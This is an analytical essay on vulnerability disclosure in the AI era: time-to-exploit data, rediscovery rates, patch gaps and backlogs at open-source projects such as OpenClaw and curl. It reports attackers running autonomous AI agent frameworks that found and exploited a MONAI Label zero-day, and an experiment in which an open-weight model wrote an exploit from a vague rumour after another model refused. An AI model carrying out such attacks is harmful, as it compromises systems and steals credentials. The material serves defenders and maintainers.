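| Mandiant | Patch release | First observed attack | Those in Mandiant's own investigations | Mean of about −7 days (2025) |
| Lbath and colleagues | CVE record | CISA listing | Those listed within 90 days of the record | Median of 2 to 5 days (each year, 2022 to 2026) |
| Garrity | CVE record | Earliest evidence of exploitation | All with first evidence in the period, of any age | Median of 80 days (first half of 2026) |

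The two medians look irreconcilable, but they mostly describe the same pattern. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full version of Garrity's analysis, divides the 495 flaws by how long the evidence took to appear:

- on or before the day of publication: 116 flaws, including two without a published record
- 1 to 31 days after publication: 75
- 32 to 365 days: 156
- more than a year: 148

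Since the median is 80 days, about 248 of the flaws had evidence of attacks by day 80. If we drop the others, as a 90-day limit roughly does, the median is near the start of the 1-to-31-day group, probably within a few days of publication. That is close to the 2 to 5 days that Lbath and colleagues found. Their figure is a good measure of how quickly the early attacks begin, but it leaves out the flaws that attackers began exploiting months or years later.

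Counted the same way, the two sources' shares for the day of publication differ more than they first appear to. On VulnCheck's list, 116 of 248 flaws (47%) had evidence of attacks by that day, compared with 24 to 30% in CISA's catalogue. This is probably because CISA needs time to confirm an attack before it lists a flaw, while VulnCheck uses the date of the earliest evidence. Intervals that end with a CISA listing are therefore somewhat too long.

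### Are attackers getting faster?

Mandiant's series and VulnCheck's falling median suggest that attacks are starting sooner after disclosure. The security company Rapid7 (2026) reports that the number of newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. It also found that the median time from publication to listing in CISA's catalogue fell. The doubling is worrying, but it shows that more flaws were attacked, not that attacks began sooner. The drop in the median covers one year, and Lbath and colleagues' medians for the same catalogue rose and fell by a few days over five years with no overall trend.

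VulnCheck's data give little support to the idea that early attacks are speeding up. About 200 flaws joined its list within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, and Garrity's comparable figures for 2024 and 2025 are 196 and 194. The share with evidence of exploitation by publication day fell. The median must therefore have dropped because of what happened after the first month. One possible cause is that attackers had more recent flaws to choose from, since the number of new CVE records rose by 45% from the previous half-year. Attackers choosing at random would then pick newer flaws, and the median would fall even if nobody worked any faster.

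Public exploit code isn't appearing sooner either. Lbath and colleagues found that it came a median of 5 days after the CVE record in 2026, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025. This measure is messy because some published exploits don't work. VulnCheck (2026) counted more than 14,400 exploits for flaws with 2025 CVE numbers and traced much of the growth in exploits to AI-generated code, some of it useless or misleading.

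AI probably didn't cause the large fall in Mandiant's series. The mean had already dropped from 63 days to 5 by 2023, before language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software. Kutscher doesn't think breaches became a direct result of AI in 2025, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human mistakes and organisational failures.

Lbath and colleagues suggest two explanations for the flat record in 2026. Defenders may have coped with more flaws at the same pace, or attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale or in ways that the catalogues pick up. On balance, the evidence suggests that a substantial minority of attacks have been very early since at least 2022, and that this had not noticeably changed by mid-2026. But the records of attack times that Lbath and colleagues used end in mid-July, before the automated attacks that Amazon and Google reported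 in the autumn.

### Most flaws are never attacked, as far as anyone knows

The figure of about 28%, often given as 28.3%, for attacks within a day of disclosure is a share of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, though it circulates as a share of all vulnerabilities. Figures of this kind leave out the far larger number with no known attack. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), for example, the figure is 28.96% of the 884 vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in 2025, or 256 vulnerabilities, up from 23.6% the year before.

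According to Garrity, the number of newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number of new CVE records. There were 495 exploited flaws, which implies about 35,000 new records. The 116 flaws with evidence of exploitation by publication day were 23% of the exploited flaws, but only about 0.3% of the new records, or one in 300.

The 1.4% is this half-year's newly exploited flaws, many of them old, divided by this half-year's new records, so it only approximates the share of flaws that attackers will ever exploit. When the number of records grows quickly, the ratio falls, because attacks on the new flaws may still be months or years away. The ratio peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023, so 1 to 3% is a reasonable estimate of the share of flaws that will ever have a known attack, though it can't include attacks that nobody noticed.

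The share of AI-discovered flaws that are exploited falls in the same range. Garrity matched 1,061 of them against VulnCheck's list and found that 14, or 1.3%, had confirmed exploitation. This is some reassurance for maintainers receiving many AI-generated reports, although most of these flaws were recent and attackers may still exploit them.

The chance of an immediate attack varies by flaw, so a maintainer shouldn't assume that it is one in 300 for each new one. Attackers have much more use for a flaw that lets a stranger run commands on thousands of machines than for one that crashes an obscure program. CISA's directive BOD 26-04 also treats flaws differently according to risk. As Garrity describes it, the directive recommends patching within as little as three days, depending on whether there is evidence of exploitation, whether attackers can automate the attack, how much control it gives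 them and whether the system is exposed to the public. In January, OpenClaw's unprotected gateways would have rated as high-risk on the last three criteria.

### What happened to other AI software

VulnCheck counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026, about 6% of the total. Some of its evidence comes from "canaries", real vulnerable machines that it puts online and watches.

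Langflow, an open-source program for building AI workflows and agents, was among the products attackers targeted. VulnCheck watched them break into canaries through two flaws, CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027. They collected credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, installed cryptocurrency miners, and tried to reach other machines. VulnCheck doesn't give the time from publication to first attack for either flaw, so the case is better evidence of what attackers want from AI software than of how soon they attack it.

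Neither Langflow flaw was on CISA's list when VulnCheck published its report. The list then included only 12 of the 61 flaws that attackers had used against the canaries in that half-year. This is a serious gap for applying the work of Lbath and colleagues to AI agents. Their finding that nothing has changed is based on CISA's list, and attackers could have become much quicker at breaking into AI tools without affecting that list.

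#### MONAI Label: an attack without a disclosure

In September 2026 an attacker's AI agents found a previously unreported flaw in MONAI Label, an open-source tool that uses AI to help label medical images. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) recounts how Amazon learned of this. On 10 September its threat intelligence team discovered a server running Cairn, an open-source framework of AI agents for penetration testing, which is authorised hacking to test a company's defences. The attacker had left the server open to the internet with no login, so Amazon could read its full history of prompts and results.

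The attacker, whom Amazon links to China with moderate confidence, had given the agents a list of university servers in East Asia and told them to "obtain shell access", which means getting to a command line. Most of their attempts failed. They spent 16 hours on one university's database and tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations on another server, both without success.

The third target ran MONAI Label. The agents mapped the program, found a file upload feature, and discovered that one of its fields let them write files where they shouldn't have been able to. They went from mapping the program to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, reports that the attacker then used the same flaw to breach a second university. Amazon is highly confident that the flaw was a zero-day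 because it found no earlier fix, advisory or mention of the flaw in any vulnerability database.

The 11 minutes in the headlines is how long the agents took to find and use the flaw, not a time-to-exploit. The campaign began on 8 September and lasted about two days. Ferris (2026), in *Cairn AI agents found a MONAI Label zero-day on their own*, dates the patch to 18 November, so the time-to-exploit by Mandiant's measure is about minus 70 days. CISA listed the flaw on 23 November, three days after Amazon published its report, and gave federal agencies until 26 November to patch it. If the CVE record appeared around the same time as Amazon's report, Lbath and colleagues' method would give about plus 3 days.

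No disclosure window could have prevented the first attack, since neither the maintainers nor any outside researcher knew about the flaw. The next two months are harder to defend, because Amazon had the attacker's records from 10 September and other users of MONAI Label had no public warning until November. Greig doesn't say when Amazon contacted the maintainers, so it isn't clear whether the time was spent analysing the records, writing the fix or waiting. Project Zero allows only 7 days for flaws under attack, and this case is a good argument for a similar limit.

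#### Google's report on automated attacks

On 16 November 2026, four days before Amazon's account, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a report on how attackers use AI. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a move from simple prompting to frameworks in which several AI agents work autonomously. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the hackers used a system called exploit_agent. According to Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, one framework exploited flaws that already had patches, without human input. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, also emphasizes the patches as the starting point.

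Whether this was the first fully automated attack depends on how "fully automated" is defined. In the Cairn campaign against the universities, a person chose the targets and the goal, but the agents planned and carried out the rest. The important difference for disclosure is that the MONAI Label flaw was unknown, while the flaws in Google's case had fixes. Owners who had already installed those fixes were safe from the exploits, however quickly the framework wrote them.

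Automation may affect hobbyists more by making attacks cheaper than by making them faster. Lbath and colleagues cite a report by the security company Gambit Security on AI agents that broke into hundreds of online retailers for $25 a target. Greig identifies the agents' framework as Cairn and the attackers as a group seeking money. At that price, breaking into a single home computer can be profitable if it holds a working key for a paid AI service.

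Otto reports that these attacks also leave plenty of traces. This helps organisations that have people to read their logs, but Amazon's security chief CJ Moses warned that an agent can find and exploit a flaw before many security teams have looked at the first alert.

### What this means for agents built by hobbyists

The cases above are a poor sample because a flaw that attackers exploit within minutes is more likely to make the news than one that nobody touches for a year. Amazon, Google and VulnCheck also sell security services, which influences the cases they choose to publicise, though it doesn't make their accounts false. The Cairn agents' long list of failures became public only because the attacker forgot to put a login on the server.

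Langflow and MONAI Label also differ from a personal agent in that, in the attacks described here, they ran on servers that strangers could reach over the internet. An agent on a laptop that accepts no outside connections is harder to reach. An OpenClaw gateway on a public server is as exposed as those servers were, and Fogel and Cohen's decoy gateway received its first probes within minutes of going online. Those minutes are counted from when the machine became visible, not from the disclosure of a flaw. Scanners that search the whole internet would probably have found it whenever it went online.

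The one new piece of evidence about OpenClaw comes from VulnCheck, which lists it among the AI products that attackers exploited in the first half of 2026 and among the products in which they exploited a flaw discovered by AI. The official records for CVE-2026-25253, by contrast, mention only a proof of concept. But VulnCheck doesn't name the OpenClaw flaw, date the attack or say who observed it, so the listing may concern a different flaw and doesn't show how soon after disclosure the attack began.

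The listing allows a rough estimate of how selective attackers were. Even if all 28 of the exploited AI product flaws on VulnCheck's list had been in OpenClaw, they would amount to only 6% of its 470 advisories. The true figure must be lower, because the 28 include flaws in Langflow, Ollama, n8n and other products. However, VulnCheck's count could be too low, since an attack on a hobbyist's computer is less likely to be noticed than an attack on a company.

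No one has measured time-to-exploit for hobbyist-built agents, so the general figures have to serve as a guide. Based on those figures, if anyone on the internet can use a flaw to take over an agent without a password, it is sensible to expect attacks by the day the flaw becomes public, and possibly sooner. There is usually more time with other flaws. Of the 379 flaws on VulnCheck's list that had no evidence of exploitation by publication day, 304 (80%) went more than a month before any appeared. An owner updating every week or two would have done so before most of those attacks.

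## Can a flaw still be kept secret until it is fixed?

The disclosure window before a flaw becomes public protects users only as long as nobody else learns of the flaw. Even if the finder and the maintainer tell no one, someone else may find it independently, which researchers call rediscovery. The fix may also reveal the flaw, because anyone who can read the changed code can work out what was wrong with the old version.

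*Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Jericho, 2026) argues that independent finders have been breaking embargoes for a long time. It also explains that companies whose products share a flaw try to publish together because, if one releases its fix early, outsiders can study it and attack the other companies' customers. Altered copies of an open-source agent are exposed in the same way when the original project publishes a fix they haven't yet adopted.

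### How often two people find the same flaw

The best-known estimate comes from RAND, an American research institute. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits from a private group, covering 2002 to 2016, to see how many of the underlying flaws other people had since found and made public. The share was a median of 0.87% in 90 days, 5.76% in a year, and 40% over all 14 years.

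If we assume the daily risk is constant, we can convert the yearly rediscovery rate, usually given as 5.7%, to any shorter period. After a year, 94.3% of flaws have no second finder, so the chance of rediscovery within t days is 1 − 0.943^(t/365), or 1.4% for 90 days and 0.11% for a week.

The same data also support a higher rate. Assuming a constant risk, Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before outsiders found its flaw. That works out at 13.5% a year, or 3.5% in 90 days. The estimates differ partly because the higher one uses only 127 of the exploits and leaves out those for abandoned software. The 5.76% figure is also a median of results that varied widely between yearly intervals.

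*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rate of rediscovery, with 15 to 20% of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities found independently at least twice within a year. The rate generally rose over the eight years the study covered, well before language models could find flaws. For Android, Google's phone operating system, the rate was 13.9% within 60 days and 20% within 90.

The two studies looked at different kinds of flaws. Ablon and Bogart studied flaws that specialists had found and kept private, and they suggest that such specialists look for different flaws than public bug hunters do and use different methods. Herr and colleagues included flaws in Android and the Chrome browser, where many people search the same code. Ablon and Bogart also counted a second discovery only if the flaw became public. Clary (2017) points out in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* that this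 doesn't measure how often an adversary finds a flaw and keeps it secret.

The assumption of constant risk is also doubtful. If the risk were constant, Android's rediscovery rate of 13.9% within 60 days would rise to 20% by day 90 and 26% by day 120. The actual rate was 20% by day 90 but only a little over 21% by day 120. Second finders may tend to come early, though part of the slowdown could be due to fixes, since people stop reporting a flaw once the vendor has repaired it. If second finders do come early, spreading a yearly figure evenly over the year understates the risk in the first weeks, when an embargo applies.

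### Eleven reports of one flaw

The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a case from April 2026 in which Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw that let anyone buy goods from an online store without paying. The company replied that he was the eleventh person to report it in about six weeks.

Ten more reports in the 42 days after the first is an average of 1.67 a week. If reports arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of a week without one is e^(−1.67), or 19%, so the chance that someone else reports the flaw within 7 days is about 81%.

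| Basis for the rate | Another finder within 7 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, 5.7% a year | 0.11% | 1.4% |
| Ablon and Bogart, average life of 6.9 years | 0.28% | 3.5% |
| Herr and colleagues, 15 to 20% a year | 0.3 to 0.4% | 4 to 5% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 1.7% | 20% |
| Anand's case | 81% | Almost 100% |

The last row describes only one flaw, so it can't serve as a general rate. The flaw was easy to exploit and was on a shop's website, where anyone could look for it. Anand also chose the case because it was striking, and few people write about a flaw that nobody else reported.

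Finders' stories also overrepresent flaws that several people found, even if every finder is equally likely to tell their story. Suppose that 99 flaws have one finder each and another has eleven. The flaw with several finders is only 1% of the flaws, but 11 of the 110 finders, or 10%, found it.

The reports also may not arrive at a steady rate. Anand quotes a worker who sorts such reports and describes waves of near-identical ones within days of a discovery made with AI. If that happened here, the risk in the first week was even higher than 81%. If instead most of the ten reports came in the sixth week, perhaps because a better model had just come out, a short embargo might have kept the flaw secret.

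The Linux kernel offers broader evidence. Its developers now publicly handle bugs found with AI. In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, complained of "enormous duplication" from people finding the same bugs with the same tools. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reports this along with new kernel documentation, according to which several researchers often find such bugs on the same day. This shows that duplicates are common enough to swamp a large project, but estimating the chance that any particular flaw has a second finder would also require counting the flaws reported only once.

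Other maintainers disagree about how far to take this. Jeremy Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for OpenStack, a set of programs for running cloud services. In April he asked on a public security mailing list whether there was still any point keeping AI-found flaws secret. A researcher posting as ROI AI (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that people were exaggerating the problem. The researcher had reported twelve flaws to OpenStack, and Stanley had not called any of them a duplicate. This is useful counter-evidence, but the sample is small. Even if 22% of such reports were duplicates, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in twelve.

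In the same discussion, Dahlman (2026) thinks the answer depends on what the discovery cost. A flaw that a small model found on a desktop computer is easier to find again than one that took tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Willy Tarreau (2026), a long-standing Linux developer, puts less weight on cost. He argues that a determined person can run a small model several times and guide it towards the flaw, so large models mostly save time.

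For a new and popular AI agent, the higher rates seem more realistic than RAND's. Its source code is public, many people are examining it, and the easy flaws are still there. Two parties independently found OpenClaw's leaking token, and two found Moltbook's open database. These are also selected cases, but Ethiack's program found the OpenClaw flaw in less than two hours, and someone else could easily have done the same.

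A second person who finds a flaw may report it rather than exploit it. Anand asks how many others found the shop's flaw and kept quiet, which nobody can know. All eleven known finders reported it, and from duplicate reports the maintainer at least learns that other people are finding the flaw. ROI AI similarly says that duplicates are a good sign of which flaws to fix first.

### When the fix gives the flaw away

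Google's Chrome team uses the term "patch gap" for the time between adding a fix to the public code and delivering it to users. In *Mind the patch gap*, Ressler (2023) warned Chrome's developers that criminals and exploit brokers could be watching the code during that time. In January, the fixes for OpenClaw's open gateways were in the public code for more than three days before they reached a stable release.

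Attackers used to need considerable skill to take advantage of this. Ablon and Bogart found that the private group took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw it had found into a fully working exploit, although it finished almost a third within a week. Davidson discovered React2Shell, a critical flaw in the widely used web framework React, and reported it four days before fixes came out in December 2025. A working exploit was circulating about 30 hours after the fixes, according to Davidson's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025).

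In 2026, Anand used a language model for most of the work of turning the code changes from a later set of React fixes into a working exploit, which took 30 minutes. The exploit could only make a program stop responding, whereas React2Shell let an outsider run commands. Anand is also an experienced researcher, and he tested the exploit on his own machine. The three times therefore don't measure a trend, but 30 minutes is short enough to matter to anyone who installs updates at the weekend.

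Research on AI systems suggests that his result wasn't a fluke. Lbath and colleagues rated what such systems had done on real software without human help. By October 2025, agents could prove that a suspected flaw was real, for example by producing a working exploit. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could do the same within months. Starting from a patch is easier, because the patch shows which lines were wrong. These results don't show how often attackers use agents this way.

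A fix can also lead people to other flaws nearby. About a week after the React2Shell fixes, React (2025) announced two more flaws that researchers had found while trying to break those fixes. Owners who had updated promptly had to update again.

It isn't always clear how a secret got out. In May 2026, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed to a five-day embargo with Linux distributions on a pair of flaws called Dirty Frag. A third party published details within hours, before any distribution had a patch. The Decoder attributes this to independent discovery, while a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion forum for programmers, says that a fix in the kernel revealed the flaws. Keeping the fix private for longer could have helped if the commenter is right, but it would have made no difference if the third party found the flaws independently.

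### Ten minutes after a patch

An alarming account of a leaking fix comes from Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge and a maintainer of the programming language OCaml. In August 2026 he was fixing a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for building web servers. The flaw let visitors read files outside a site's shared folder by using a specially encoded address. Sapphire Livingstone had reported it privately, and *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)* credits three people besides Madhavapeddy with reviewing the fix.

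Madhavapeddy posted the patch publicly for discussion, which would normally take a few days, with a release in a week or two. He reported that his own website was receiving probes for this kind of flaw within about ten minutes (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*). He concluded that automated tools were monitoring public code repositories.

Server logs record when the requests arrived, which addresses they came from and what they asked for, but not why somebody sent them. Scanners have tried tricks of this kind on websites for decades, whether or not there is a new patch, so how suspicious the timing looks depends on how often Madhavapeddy's site received such probes on an ordinary day. If one usually came every two hours, the chance of seeing one in any given ten minutes would be 8%, and the timing would look suspicious. At one every 20 minutes, the chance would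 be 39%, and the timing would mean very little.

His explanation may still be right. The patch had his name on it, so his website was an obvious place to test for the flaw. The evidence would be stronger if the site had received no such requests the day before, or if other sites using cohttp had seen the same burst. Even then, the requests could have come from curious readers of the discussion, and they would show only that someone probed for the flaw, not that an attack succeeded.

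To test how little an attacker would need to know, Madhavapeddy also gave AI models only a vague description of the flaw, according to tl;dr sec's *Bug Rumors → Exploits, Version Control DFIR, Agentic Worms*. Claude Fable refused to help, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, wrote an exploit in under a minute. One model's refusal is therefore a weak barrier as long as another capable model will write the exploit.

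The test had no control, as a commenter in another Hacker News discussion pointed out. If someone invents a rumour about a flaw and asks a model to find it, the model may well find a real one. If that is true of cohttp, the hint was unnecessary, and anyone who thought of checking the library could have found the flaw. Testing whether hints matter would require giving models true hints, false hints and no hints for many programs, and comparing the results. Either result would be bad for embargoes, but stricter secrecy would help only if hints make flaws easier to find.

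### Private, quiet or immediate fixes

An open-source maintainer can keep a fix private until release, put it in the public code without mentioning security, or publish and release it straight away.

GitHub lets maintainers write a fix in a temporary private copy of the project. This closes the patch gap, but Madhavapeddy objects that maintainers then can't use the automatic tests that normally run on every change. Those tests matter for security fixes, which are sometimes incomplete. Private fixes also pile up. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying tool, described keeping a dozen on separate branches until the next release and hoping they wouldn't conflict. He had considered putting them straight into the public code, but decided against it for the time being.

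Private work also leaks by accident. Stanley reported that the flood of reports was causing more accidental embargo breaches, and that overworked developers were pasting secret reports into public AI services. People worry that a model will learn the flaw and repeat it to others, but colleagues told Stanley that new data takes about six months to reach a model, well beyond OpenStack's 90-day limit. Dahlman warns that anyone who receives a secret may leak it, but thinks AI tools are probably the bigger risk, citing a coding agent that can read files without asking for confirmation.

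Tarreau prefers to fix flaws publicly but quietly. He removes unnecessary details from the description of the change, adds the change to the code and issues a release. He reasons that as long as the maintainer waits, users remain exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

Old evidence shows that quiet fixes don't stay hidden. In *How Open Should Open Source Be?*, Barth, Li and colleagues studied Firefox 3, a 2008 version of the web browser. Descriptions of changes linked to bug reports, and if outsiders couldn't open the report, the change probably concerned security. This was enough to identify security fixes immediately on 260 of 300 days. After Mozilla, which makes Firefox, obscured the descriptions, the researchers trained a program on details such as each change's author. Over eight months, the program's findings could have given an attacker five extra months with an unfixed flaw.

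Language models can read the changed code as well as the details around it. Jeff Kaufman argued in a May 2026 post that attackers now have more reason to inspect every change, because so many are security fixes and AI makes them easy to check. He tested this by asking a model about one such fix. A commenter on Hacker News objected that asking a model outright whether a change fixes a security flaw encourages it to say yes, and Kaufman agreed that the test added little evidence. A proper test would mix the fix with many ordinary changes and count the false alarms. However, another commenter pointed out that attackers can tolerate false alarms, since they can have a stronger model try to produce an exploit for every "maybe".

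The people who need a quiet fix are the most likely to miss it. Greg KH (2026), in the same mailing-list discussion as Stanley, quotes Yves-Alexis Perez's complaint that people who package software for others overlook important fixes if nobody points them out. Hobbyists are even more likely to overlook them, because they have no reason to read code changes. I would expect more owners than attackers to miss a quiet fix to an AI agent.

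Releasing the fix at once, with a clear advisory, gives owners the same information as attackers. Chrome comes close to this because it is a single program that updates itself. Madhavapeddy points out that this is harder for a library, which sits inside many products its maintainer doesn't control. After the cohttp release, the Linux distribution Debian still listed all its packaged versions as vulnerable (*CVE-2026-82481*). Large hosting companies can sometimes block an attack before it reaches their customers' sites, as some did for React2Shell, but an agent on a home computer usually lacks that protection.

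Fixing flaws quickly has risks, because automatic updates can deliver a malicious release as quickly as a good one, and a hurried fix may break the program. Having everyone run the newest development code would get fixes to users faster, but Tarreau thinks this causes more problems than it solves, because developers then have nowhere to try risky changes.

Kaufman proposes keeping embargoes but making them very short, since AI can also help defenders write fixes quickly. Some commenters doubted that this would help much. One argued that organisations that can patch within hours are already fairly safe, and that everybody else will still take days or weeks. Another, tptacek, said that embargoes had always kept useful information from people who could protect themselves without a patch. OpenClaw's owners, for example, could have taken an exposed gateway off the internet in January, before any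 fix existed, if they had known that they needed to.

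## Can a small project write fixes and get them installed in time?

Very short embargoes suit a project that can write a fix within days and whose users install it soon afterwards. In January, OpenClaw's maintainers fixed the token leak in about two days. By late February, though, the project was publishing more than twelve advisories a day, and scans had already found many gateways still running old versions.

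### More reports in a month than in ten years

In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Willison (2026) quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, as saying that the project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in the month before his comment of 28 August 2026. About 75% of the recent reports, or some 30, contained something that needed attention. Craig-Wood used AI tools to sort the reports and draft fixes, but the work still took up a huge amount of his time.

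GitHub has also become slower to assign CVE numbers. It used to take two or three days for rclone's advisories, but by August it took three to four weeks, so Craig-Wood was publishing releases marked "CVE-PENDING" instead. The likely cause is the rise in new CVE records. Lbath and colleagues counted 4,302 in January 2026 and 16,949 in October, and six issuers, including GitHub, account for two thirds of the year's increase. Owners can install the fix without a number, but a tool that looks up flaws by CVE number can't warn them until one is assigned.

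Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, publishes detailed figures on the same problem. Companies that buy support have paid for him to work on curl full time since 2019. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that curl received more than one security report a day in May, double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. According to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours on a Swedish public holiday, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier.

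For each report, somebody has to check the claim, judge how serious it is, write a patch, find out which version introduced the flaw, write the advisory and correspond with the finder. Most of curl's reporters have never sent the project anything before, so they often don't know what it regards as a vulnerability. First-time finders are common elsewhere too. Lbath and colleagues found that they received 70% of the credits in 2026 CVE records that name a finder, up from 51% in 2025.

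Better reports have given curl's maintainers more work. They can reject nonsense fairly quickly, but a real flaw needs a patch, an advisory and a release. In six years of paying rewards for flaws, curl received 520 reports and confirmed 78 vulnerabilities, or 15%, according to a post by Stenberg (bagder). The confirmed share fell to about 5% in 2025 as people sent in AI-written nonsense, and curl stopped paying rewards in January 2026. From about March, the reports were mostly good. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, slightly more than in all six years of rewards.

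In July curl's maintainers took a break and accepted no vulnerability reports for 33 days, except from customers with support contracts. Stenberg (2026) called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He had thought worried companies might buy contracts to keep access, but none did. He didn't yet know whether attackers had gained anything from the pause. If a finder had sent a report on 1 July with a fixed 45-day disclosure deadline, like CERT/CC's normal one, the maintainers would have had 12 days left when they returned.

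### What AI tools take off a maintainer's hands

AI tools can also help projects that receive vulnerability reports, and curl uses several. Stenberg estimates that before Anthropic's Mythos model scanned the code in May, other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months. The tools also review proposed changes before the maintainers accept them.

Triage is harder to hand over to the tools, because they are poor at judging what counts as a vulnerability. In 2025 two of them listed 809 possible issues, and about 15% led to fixes, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. The Mythos report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but after several hours of work the security team agreed with only one. An outside engineer's week of review in June, probably with OpenAI's models, found 22 issues and one confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's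 *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

The clearest test came in November, when Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five of them, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The last had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The scanner was good at finding mistakes, since 41 of the 45 reports pointed to something real, but bad at identifying which ones mattered for security. A project that accepted its labels would have written 45 advisories when it needed five.

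Many of the 45 came with a proposed patch. A few were almost exactly right, but in most cases a person had to study the report and write the fix. When Stenberg described the batch, eleven of the bugs were still open. Other projects have had better results. Lbath and colleagues cite one AI agent that adapted existing fixes to older versions of the Linux kernel, where maintainers accepted everything it submitted. They also cite another programme whose patches the maintainers accepted 69% of the time. People reviewed the patches in both cases. In a benchmark where a language model worked alone, it introduced new vulnerabilities.

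A finder can save the maintainers some of this work. Stenberg asks for a short explanation in the finder's own words, a script that reproduces the problem, and a patch. The patch is useful even if it is only 80% right. Without the script, the maintainers have to write one to test the fix.

It is much harder to say what changed at OpenClaw after Steinberger joined OpenAI. Nobody seems to have published how many people now handle its security reports, who pays them or how much of the sorting they leave to AI. Advisories kept appearing into April, so somebody was still handling reports, but the advisories don't show how long the finders had waited. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of OpenClaw's CVEs as just over 100 in May, compared with at least 470 advisories. Unless that count missed many CVEs, most of the advisories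 had no CVE number, and an owner who relied on a CVE scanner would have heard about only a minority of them.

### Fix times are steady, but many reports never get a fix

The extra load hasn't yet lengthened the usual time from report to fix, at least where researchers have measured it. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which normally gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw. For flaws that vendors fixed, the median time was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. It was 148 days in the latest quarter, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 flaws.

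A median so close to the deadline could mean that fixes take that long to write, or that vendors plan their work around the deadline. Chrome's figures suggest that a well-staffed team can be much faster. In 2026, Chrome fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days, or 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* similarly found that large companies with early access to Mythos more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. These companies employ people to do this work, and there is no comparable series for projects run by volunteers.

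For small projects, the share of reports that get a fix at all is probably more informative than the median. Lbath and colleagues compared programmes that send reports in different ways:

| How the reports arrive | Programme | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the project's own workflow | OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service, within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
| Selected by people or sent in small numbers | Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 93% |
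| | Big Sleep, Google's AI flaw finder | 87 | 94% |
| | FuzzingBrain, an AI system | 62 | 58% |
| Sent in bulk to outside maintainers | syzbot, an automatic tester for the Linux kernel, within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
| | Patch the Planet, run by the security firm Trail of Bits | 2,118 | 24% |
| | Anthropic, after review by a security firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| | Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |
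| | XBOW, an AI system, on the reporting platform HackerOne | 1,060 | 12% |

Lbath and colleagues warn against concluding from the table that finders should simply send fewer, better reports, because the programmes differ in the software they target and in the validity, severity and age of their reports. Project Zero mostly deals with large vendors, who would fix more flaws however the reports arrived. Low fix rates for bulk reports also predate language models, as syzbot's figures from 2019 to 2023 show.

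Even the two Anthropic rows, which have the same finder, may not be a fair comparison, because the reviewing firm may have had more serious flaws to report or sent its reports earlier. Most of the figures are totals up to a certain date, so a programme that sent many reports last month will look worse than one that sent them last year.

Low fix rates are a problem for any fixed deadline, whatever their cause. Of the 3,216 reports that Anthropic sent directly, 3,051 had no fix by early November. Some of those were probably invalid, and others were recent. But finders who published everything in such a batch after 90 days could easily reveal more unfixed flaws than fixed ones.

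### A queue at OpenClaw's pace

A small team can fall behind quickly. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 150 OpenClaw advisories in the second wave, which covered the last twelve days of February, or 12.5 a day. If reports arrive at this rate and a team can handle five a day, the backlog grows by 7.5 a day and reaches 90 after twelve days. If the team takes reports in order, a new one then waits 90 / 5 = 18 days before anyone starts on it.

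The backlog would remain after the rush ends, because the third wave brought 247 advisories in 46 days, or 5.4 a day, which is still slightly above the team's capacity. By mid-April 107 reports would be waiting, and a new one would wait three weeks. A team that could handle eight a day would have a backlog of 54 at the end of February and would clear it in about three weeks. Even a little paid help, enough to handle three more reports a day, can therefore prevent a permanent backlog if it comes at the right time.

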